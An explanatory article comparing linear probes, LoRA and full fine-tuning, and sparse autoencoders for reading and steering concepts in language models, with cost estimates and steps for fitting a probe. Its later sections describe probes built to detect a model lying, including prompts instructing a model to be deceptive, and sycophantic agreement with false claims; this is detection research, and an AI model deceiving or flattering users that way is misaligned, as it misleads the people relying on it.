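# Linear probes, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders for reading and steering concepts in language models

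## Reading, steering and the three methods

Linear probes, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders are methods for detecting a concept in a language model and for changing how strongly it shows in the model's output. A concept here is any property of a text or of the model's behaviour that someone wants to detect or change, such as deceit, flattery or a bug in code. Another example is the presence of personal data, which companies already need to detect. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that the interpretability company Goodfire built for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agent before any further processing.

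### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in a way that much later work uses. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear operation and adds its result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

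An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer, usually taken from the residual stream. It contains hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a very large one, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model whose activations Goodfire used.

Activations are useful for detection because they reflect context. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones, so the activation for "May" can differ depending on whether the sentence so far is about a person or a calendar. Information can't move in the other direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the activation for "bar" is the same in both because the words that clarify its meaning come later. Similarly, a detector of personal data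 has less context at the first word of a message than it does a few tokens later.

### The two tasks

In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares many of these methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) define reading and steering as operations on an activation h. Reading, which they call concept detection, computes a score from h for how strongly the concept is present. Each token gets its own score, but people usually label whole texts, so reading also needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the text. AXBENCH uses the largest token score. Steering replaces h with an edited version while the model runs, and the later layers compute from that version. For example, a company can use reading to detect personal data in a message and discard the message before storing it, and steering to make a model less likely to write out somebody's phone number.

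Fine-tuning can also be used for both reading and steering, but it works by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the layers that determine what the model computes. This requires gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and the model's activations on them | One vector and one number |
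| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples or sample texts, plus the model's weights and gradients | A changed model, or a small addition to the old one |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of unlabelled text, the model's activations on it, and a way to label the results | A dictionary of thousands or millions of directions |

### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering by adding a vector all assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for personal data, activations on personal data lie further along some vector than activations on other text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept that a network uses has such a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong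 form is false. One counterexample is that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Under the weak form, researchers have to check whether each concept has a direction in each model.

The survey also separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that the activation differences between pairs of texts that differ only in the concept all lie in one shared subspace. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, which probing relies on, and the third is that adding a vector can change it, which steering relies on. An earlier proof by Park and colleagues unifies the three claims under a suitable definition of length and angle, but it covers only a model's last layer, and probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. So even if a probe detects personal data well at a middle layer, steering along its direction may not add or remove personal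 data.

How well a linear probe works depends as much on how the concept is defined as on the geometry of the model's representations. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", but only 62% to 75% when they classified them as black or white. The lower figures had looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. "Personal data" is a category from law and business, and a model may well have no single direction for it. Goodfire's classifiers sorted tokens into names, addresses, phone numbers, emails and none of these.

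### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with one learned direction:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a number that shifts every score by the same amount. The dot product multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds the results, so it measures how far the activation lies along w. The whole probe for Llama 3.1 8B is 4,097 numbers. A sigmoid function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which a token counts as personal data.

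To fit the probe, researchers label examples, run them through the model, store the activations and search for the w and b that give positive examples high probabilities and negative examples low ones. The model stays frozen, and no gradient enters it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they can measure at many places without influencing what they measure. The search is easy because the problem is convex and has no poor local solutions. There are other ways to choose w, such as the difference in means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

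Scoring token by token suits a concept like personal data, since an address may fill only a dozen tokens in a document of two thousand. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B by inserting passages of personal data into half of a set of long documents, training detectors on 1,000 texts and testing them on 100. A non-linear probe that received each document as a single pooled vector reached 72% accuracy, while two detectors that kept track of position reached 100%. The perfect scores probably overstate how well the detectors recognize personal data, because a passage inserted from another source can stand out for other reasons. The 28-point gap still shows how much information can be lost by pooling a document into a single vector.

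The same w can serve for steering. The edit is

h ← h + α·w

where α is the steering strength, positive to bring the concept out and negative to hold it back. The direction need not come from a probe. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the result while the model continued the words "I hate you because", it produced a declaration of love. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports the equivalent for personal data: suppressing a direction while the model runs reduces the personal data it writes and preserves the quality of the text. Edits of this kind usually need less data than fine-tuning does, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors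 in Language Models* (2026), though, as that title suggests, they do not always work.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour by changing or adding weights. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. To read a concept, one adds a small classification layer on top of a model and trains them together to output the label. Goodfire did this with DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, as a baseline for its probes. To change what a model writes, one instead trains it on sample texts, such as requests for a stranger's address paired with replies that withhold it. Either way, the result is a new model as large as the original, and each further task requires another.

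LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids the extra copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a correction to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If the original weight matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. Training updates only A and B. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights; with r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or keep A and B in a separate file and swap them in when needed.

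For most purposes, LoRA loses little performance by training so few parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. To match full fine-tuning, LoRA must be applied to all the weight matrices in every layer. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which performed clearly worse in the later experiments. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, by Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when they perform equally well.

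### The sparse autoencoder

Probes and fine-tuning start from a concept that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled text and is used to find whatever directions the model uses. SAEs rely on a second hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts directions that are almost at right angles. In the framework of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. If superposition holds, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which the SAE is meant to recover.

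Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. With h for the activation, their SAE has two steps:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each i is a latent, one entry in the dictionary. The encoder, on the first line, takes the dot product of the activation with the latent's detecting direction eᵢ, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero (which is all that ReLU does). The decoder multiplies each latent's value fᵢ by its writing direction dᵢ and adds everything up into ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. Training adjusts all these vectors, with the language model frozen, to minimise

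loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which applies to every active latent and drives most latents to zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the writing direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match, without making the latents any sparser. Some newer SAEs penalise the number of active latents directly.

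Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include a concept someone cares about. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that none of ten million sample tokens activated them.

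The encoder has the same formula as a linear probe followed by a ReLU, so Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Another language model usually supplies the labels later. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first record which texts activate each latent. They then show 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, which describes what the excerpts have in common. To catch descriptions that explain nothing, they test whether a model can use the description to distinguish texts that activate the latent from texts that do not.

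Such labels can be loose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports the label "parts of individual names, especially last names" for the first latent in one dictionary. The label scored 0.33, which is the correlation between the latent's real values and those a language model predicted from the label. Anyone who wants to detect personal data with an SAE therefore has to search the labels for names, phone numbers and other personal details, and decide which latents together make up the concept. Goodfire instead trained a classifier on the latents' values, a method it calls an SAE probe, but this again requires labelled examples.

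To steer with an SAE, one can add a latent's writing direction to the activation, just as with w. Alternatively, one can set the latent to a chosen value, decode, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) intervenes on SAE latents to protect personal data.

### Origins

Probes began in computer vision, where Alain and Bengio fitted them to image classifiers such as ResNet-50. The idea that directions can carry meaning goes back at least to the word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that makes a frozen GPT-2 write a given sentence. They called these steering vectors, and averaged them over 100 positive and 100 negative reviews to get an offset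 that could flip a sentence's sentiment. A year later, Turner and colleagues found steering vectors without gradient descent. SAEs are older than either line of work, and early ones found edges in images, according to *Position* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to train them on language models, in 2023, using models with 70 and 410 million weights. Templeton and colleagues trained them on a commercial model in May 2024.

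### Measuring errors

Suppose a detector of personal data scores nine messages. Four contain personal data and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five do not, and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses one of the four, so its false negative rate, the share of positive examples it misses, is 25%. It wrongly flags one of the five, so its false positive rate, the share of negative examples it flags, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the false negative rate to zero but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Rakuten's priority was to avoid missing personal data, so its case called for accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

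AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The nine messages form 20 pairs of one positive and one negative message, and the positive message scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be unusable when the concept is rare. If one message in a thousand contains personal data, this detector, with its threshold at 0.5, would catch 75 of the 100 such messages in a set of 100,000 and raise 19,980 false alarms.

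## What each method costs to build and to run

A detector with a low error rate can still require too many resources to build or run. It mostly needs compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It also needs labels, memory, storage and a search for good settings, and for a single concept these can matter more than the compute.

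### Counting operations

For a model with P parameters, or weights, the usual rules of thumb per token are:

- about 2P FLOPs for a forward pass, which runs the model without training it
- about 4P FLOPs for training with LoRA
- about 6P FLOPs for full fine-tuning

The 2P comes from matrix multiplication. To multiply a weight matrix by a vector, a layer multiplies each weight by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum. Each weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token.

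Training adds a backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first. Thinking Machines counts the operations for a square weight matrix W with N rows, and so N² weights. The forward pass takes N² multiply-adds. The backward pass takes another N² to find how the error depends on the layer's input, which carries the error back to earlier layers. It takes N² more to find how the error depends on W, which determines how to change the weights. The total is 3N² multiply-adds, or 6 FLOPs per weight.

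LoRA leaves W fixed, so it doesn't compute the gradient for W. It still computes the gradient for the layer's input, because the error has to pass through W to reach the small matrices in earlier layers. That leaves 2N² multiply-adds, plus 6NR for the small matrices A and B, where R is their rank. With N = 3,584 and R = 8, the 6NR term adds 0.7%, so LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

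These rules leave out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. That part grows with the length of the text, but it adds less than 1% for texts of 200 tokens.

### A worked comparison

Suppose someone has a model the size of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 9 billion parameters and activations of 3,584 numbers each. They also have 1,000 labelled texts of 200 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all.

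Building a probe requires running the model over the texts once and storing the activations, which takes 200,000 × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Fitting the probe takes about 14,000 FLOPs per activation for each pass through the data, so even a hundred passes add only 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Stopping the model at the layer the probe reads saves computation, and roughly halves it for a probe at layer 20 of 42.

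Fine-tuning can't reuse stored activations, because each update changes the model. Every pass over the texts has to run the whole model again. Three passes, a modest number, take 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with LoRA and 3.2 × 10¹⁶ with full fine-tuning.

For the SAE, we assume a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of unlabelled text. The encoder and decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 weights, about 940 million together. Training them takes 6 FLOPs per weight per token, or 5.6 × 10⁹ per token, which is less than a third of the compute used to run the language model to produce each activation. Over 8 billion tokens, collecting the activations takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and training the SAE takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 1.9 × 10²⁰.

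| Method | FLOPs to build | Multiple of the probe's cost | Time on one H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 9 seconds |
| LoRA, three passes | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 | 54 seconds |
| Full fine-tuning, three passes | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 | 81 seconds |
| SAE, 131,072 latents | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | about 50,000 | 5.5 days |

The last column assumes that an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of its peak. It doesn't account for memory limits, which can mean that full fine-tuning needs several chips.

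A published timing supports the SAE estimate. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips at about 50.8% of their peak speed. Each chip's peak is 123 trillion FLOPs per second, so the batch took 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The counting rule gives 2.3 × 10¹³ if the activations came from Gemma 2 9B.

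For one concept, LoRA uses less than ten times as much compute as a probe, and both take under a minute. Loading the model onto the chip may take as long. Compute alone is a poor reason to choose a probe over LoRA at this scale, but it is a better one with many concepts or trial runs.

### How much text an SAE needs

The SAE's cost depends almost entirely on the number of training tokens. The assumed 8 billion comes from Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the widths in between on 8 billion. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and largely keeps this training method. It still describes a full suite of SAEs as costly compared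 with probes or steering vectors.

Google DeepMind has published two consistent figures for the compute used to build the first suite. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so by the 6P rule both figures come to between 6 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOPs.

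That averages about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for each of the more than 2,000 SAEs in the suite, a sixth of the compute in the worked example. The average is lower partly because some of these SAEs are smaller and partly because they share computation. A single pass of the language model yields activations for every layer, and SAEs with different sparsity penalties can train on the same activations. Training many SAEs together therefore takes less compute per SAE than training one alone.

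Other papers used very different amounts of training data. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) trained SAEs on 10 billion tokens, even for a language model with only 135 million parameters. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Training made four passes through 10 billion tokens on 32 H200s, though the loss had mostly levelled off after about 4,000 steps. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained most of its SAEs on only 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, between 1/80 and 1/320 of the number used for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

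In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost by training SAEs on less data. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

Training an SAE on fewer activations barely reduced its reconstruction quality. The test replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0% is the performance with all activations set to zero and 100% is the original performance. One SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B scored 99.5% with 500 million activations and 99.3% with 5 million. Accuracy at detecting a concept with the single best latent fell more, from 80.5% to 75.6% at one sparsity setting and from 80.8% to 79.1% at another.

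The latents themselves changed far more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in the small-data SAE with one in the reference, once by detecting direction and once by writing direction. They counted a strict match only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The share of strict matches on Gemma 2 2B was:

| Activations used | BatchTopK SAE | Standard ReLU SAE |
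|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the highest latent values across a batch of tokens. The looser matches could be misleading. For example, one latent in a ReLU SAE with 5 million activations responded to medical words, while its match in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

A small budget may therefore be enough for someone who will test the latents on labelled examples anyway, but it is riskier for someone who treats a latent as a discovery about the model. More data may not fully remove that risk. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different latents.

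The choice of activations given to the SAE also affects the results. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were far apart instead of sampling at random, automatic descriptions of the latents were more accurate in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse.

However, the experiment doesn't show a hundredfold saving in compute. Ghosh and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from a stream of 500 million tokens, so the language model still had to process the whole stream. That step accounts for three quarters of the compute in the worked example. Stopping after 5 million tokens would save that compute, but the activations would come from far fewer documents, and the results could be worse.

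### When an SAE pays for itself

Building an SAE takes as much compute as building 50,000 probes, but it provides 131,072 latents. Each latent therefore takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 40% of the compute for a probe. The SAE saves compute overall only if someone wants more than about 52,000 of its latents and would otherwise have collected 1,000 new texts to train a probe for each. That threshold falls to about 3,300 latents if the SAE is trained on 500 million tokens, and to about 330 if it is trained on 50 million.

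The number of useful latents in a dictionary can be well below its nominal size. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the latents in Gemma Scope probably overlap, and most of the latents in the largest dictionary by Templeton and colleagues were dead.

The break-even calculation also assumes that every concept needs its own texts, but concepts can often share them. Once somebody has stored the activations for 1,000 messages, a second probe on the same messages takes only the 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for fitting. If the messages have labels for four kinds of personal data, four probes take practically the same compute as one, while four separate LoRA adapters (an adapter is one set of the small matrices A and B) take four times as much as one. The SAE in the worked example would need hundreds of millions of useful latents, far more than it has, to break even with probes that share their texts.

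Training an SAE therefore takes less compute than training probes only when someone wants hundreds or thousands of concepts with little overlap in their data. A better reason to train an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label, which probes cannot do.

If a suitable SAE already exists, its users don't have to train one. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Many other models have no public SAEs, and even existing SAEs may lack usable labels. AXBENCH stopped at Gemma 2 9B because no public list of concepts existed for the SAEs of the 27B model.

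### Running a detector

A deployed detector may process billions of tokens, so its running cost can soon exceed the cost of building it. For the same 9-billion-parameter model, the extra compute for each token is:

| Detector | Extra FLOPs per token | Share of the model's own forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | about 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| One latent of a JumpReLU SAE | about 7,000 | 0.00004% |
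| Full SAE encoder | 9.4 × 10⁸ | 5% |
| Separate 9-billion-parameter classifier | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 100% |

The probe needs a single dot product of length 3,584. The SAE encoder needs one for each of its 131,072 latents, which is still only about 5% of the compute the model already uses.

Whether someone can compute one latent without the others depends on how the SAE sets latents to zero. In a standard SAE, a latent's value depends only on its own detecting direction and constant. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, also give each latent its own threshold and set any value below it to zero. With either type, someone can use the relevant latent alone and run it exactly like a probe.

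A TopK SAE instead keeps the k highest values on each token and sets all others to zero. Wu and colleagues point out that checking whether one latent is among them requires computing every latent, and therefore loading the whole encoder. They put BatchTopK SAEs in the same group. The user can avoid loading the whole encoder by replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold after training, which makes the SAE behave like a JumpReLU one.

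A LoRA classifier needs its own forward pass even if it shares its base weights with the deployed model, because the adapter changes the activations from the first adapted layer onwards. Sharing the weights saves memory, but the classifier still uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token.

The classifier can be smaller than the model it checks. One with 300 million parameters needs 6 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, which is less than the full SAE encoder but still more than 80,000 times as much as a probe.

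The probe's advantage depends on the large model already reading the text for another purpose, as when a company checks the messages to its own AI agent. Searching an archive of old messages would require running the large model just to get the activations. That would take 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token if the model ran through all its layers, or about half that if it stopped at a middle layer, and the 300-million-parameter classifier would need far less compute. A company that uses another firm's model through an interface that returns only text can't run a probe on that model.

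Steering has similar running costs. Adding a direction takes 3,584 additions per token once somebody has multiplied it by the steering strength. Setting an SAE latent to a chosen value looks more expensive, because it seems to need the whole encoder and decoder. But the decoder is linear, so everything except the chosen latent cancels out:

h ← h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here v is the new value, fᵢ is the latent's current value and dᵢ is its writing direction. With a JumpReLU SAE, setting the latent to v takes one dot product and one vector addition. A merged LoRA adapter adds no computation when the model runs, and a separate one of rank 8 adds less than 1%.

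### Memory and storage

The methods differ more in memory than in compute. The 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and collecting activations for a probe needs little more. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and, with the common optimizer Adam, two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits each, these add 108 gigabytes. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

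Probes, adapters and fully fine-tuned models also differ in size. A probe for this model takes up 14 kilobytes. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-8 adapter takes up roughly 50 megabytes. Each fully fine-tuned model takes up another 18 gigabytes. For 100 concepts, that is 1.4 megabytes of probes, 5 gigabytes of adapters or 1.8 terabytes of models. A hundred adapters are manageable because a server can keep many in memory and use different ones for different requests in the same batch, but a hundred full models are much harder to serve.

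Storing activations is easy when training a probe but a serious engineering problem when training an SAE. The 200,000 activations in the worked example take up 2.9 gigabytes for one layer at 32 bits per number, or about 120 gigabytes for all 42 layers. Averaging each text into one vector would reduce the one-layer total to 14 megabytes but might lose short passages. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes per layer and site for 8 billion tokens, and about 20 pebibytes for the whole suite. (A tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes, and a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes.) Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

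Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. They chose storage because they wanted to retrain SAEs repeatedly with different settings. They recommend generating activations during training if the settings are known in advance, or if the disks are too small or too slow. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

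### Labels

Labelled examples for a probe or a fine-tuned classifier can be very cheap if a language model writes them. For AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write texts containing a given concept for less than $0.00006 each. They saved money on negative examples by reusing them for many concepts.

The same team reports about $0.008 per concept for its own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer a concept. They used 144 examples per concept, which at $0.00006 each come to $0.0086, so the figure seems to cover little besides the data. At that rate, directions for 16,000 concepts, as many as the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries contain, would cost about $130. Wu and colleagues built a dictionary of this size, and adding another concept to it doesn't require retraining the others. They also tried ReFT-r1 with as few as six examples and found that its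 performance levelled off beyond a certain number, so the data could cost even less.

These prices are for short texts. GPT-4o mini cost $0.60 per million output tokens at the time, so $0.00006 buys at most 100 tokens. The prices also exclude human work. Labelling 1,000 real messages by hand, at one minute each, takes about 17 hours, compared with a few seconds of compute for either a probe or LoRA.

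With an SAE, the labelling comes after training instead of before. Suppose that, to describe each latent, a language model with 70 billion parameters reads 40 excerpts of 30 tokens, in the style of Paulo and colleagues. For 131,072 latents, that is 160 million tokens and 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 12% of the compute used to train the SAE. Checking the descriptions takes more compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Anthropic's Claude as a judge for one evaluation.

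Jørgensen and Hansen avoided language-model descriptions by matching latents with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. For most of the site's forums, the whole experiment, including steering tests, ran within 24 hours on a single H100 node. The method takes little compute compared with training an SAE, but it needs labelled texts, so it loses one of the SAE's main advantages over a probe.

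### Searching for good settings

Few people find the best layer, learning rate or steering strength on the first attempt, so the compute needed for each additional trial can matter more than the compute needed for the first. Additional trials take little compute for probes, because one forward pass yields the activations at every layer, and fitting a probe at each of the 42 layers adds only about 0.3% to the compute used to collect them.

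Each new learning rate or rank requires another LoRA training run, so trying five learning rates takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, as much as 30 probes. Thinking Machines found that across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, which gives users a good starting point.

SAE projects can use far more compute on trial runs than on training the final SAE. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, training a transcoder for a single layer took about 3 H200-hours, but all the runs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300. The compute needed for probing isn't always negligible either. In the same paper's evaluation, storing activations for a benchmark of sparse probes, which use only a few latents, took about 75 H200-hours, and fitting the probes took several thousand CPU-hours.

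Steering requires a search over strengths for each concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions, with up to 128 tokens per response. That is up to 17,920 tokens, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the compute needed for the probe in the worked example. The search takes longer than this comparison suggests, because the model generates its responses one token at a time and a judge must then rate all 140 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept.

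Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly, generating 20 responses at every strength from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, or 400 responses per latent. This search takes the same amount of work whether the direction comes from a probe or an SAE. Fine-tuning avoids it because the training determines how strongly the concept appears.

### Refitting when the model changes

A direction is specific to one layer of one model. When a developer replaces or retrains the model, a probe's owner can run the same labelled texts through the new version and refit the probe for another 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A LoRA adapter needs a new training run, which takes another 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A separate classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the activations of the model it checks, so it needs retraining only if the texts change.

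Training an SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute, but this may not be necessary for a model related to one that already has an SAE. For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, which Google had trained further to follow users' requests, McDougall and colleagues started with the original models' SAEs and continued training them on real users' prompts and the new models' responses. This made training converge faster and kept the latents comparable between the two versions.

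Directions trained on one model can sometimes be transferred to another without refitting. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for the same concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then learned a linear map with a constant term from the 2B directions to the 9B ones. On 500 held-out concepts, the mapped directions detected concepts in the 9B model about as well as directions trained there, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.966. Steering was less effective, with an average score of 0.541 against 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 2. Learning the map took thousands of pairs of directions, so it can save work for someone with a large collection, but for someone with only a few probes, refitting them takes less work.

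## How to fit a linear probe

Fitting a linear probe takes seconds of compute, so its quality depends mostly on the examples and on a few choices along the way. The steps are:

1. Define the concept precisely enough that two people would label the same text alike.
2. Collect positive and negative texts, and set some aside for validation and testing.
3. Run the model over the texts and save its activations at several layers.
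4. Choose which tokens to read and how to pool their scores.
5. Compute a direction at each layer and keep the layer that does best on the validation texts.
6. Set a threshold, using texts like those the probe will meet in use.

### Defining the concept

If one annotator counts a company's public phone number as personal data and another doesn't, a probe trained on their labels will learn something between the two definitions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) avoided this problem by narrowing "truth" to the factual accuracy of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

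Concepts that describe the model's own behaviour need more care. A model that states a wrong date may be lying or mistaken. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) separated lies from mistakes by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then fitted probes on its answers to prompts that pressed it towards a wrong answer.

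The negative examples define the concept as much as the positive ones do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of its negative examples, the reply agrees with a true claim. Without those examples, a probe that detected any agreement would have seemed to detect sycophancy perfectly.

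### Collecting the texts

Ideally, positive and negative texts differ only in the concept, because a probe can exploit any other difference. Matched pairs come closest to this. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used a design from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They put each of 306 true facts into two conversations, one instructing the model to be honest and the other instructing it to be deceptive. In both, the model's reply is the same fact with its last five words cut off. The activations on the reply can differ only because attention carries information forward from the instruction. Bajwa and Poesio used only the activations on the reply, since the instruction contains the label.

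Pairing also cancels out whatever the members of a pair share, because the difference between the two class averages equals the average difference within pairs. Related texts should stay on the same side of the train/test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, split 5,882 true and false answers by question, so that no question appeared on both sides.

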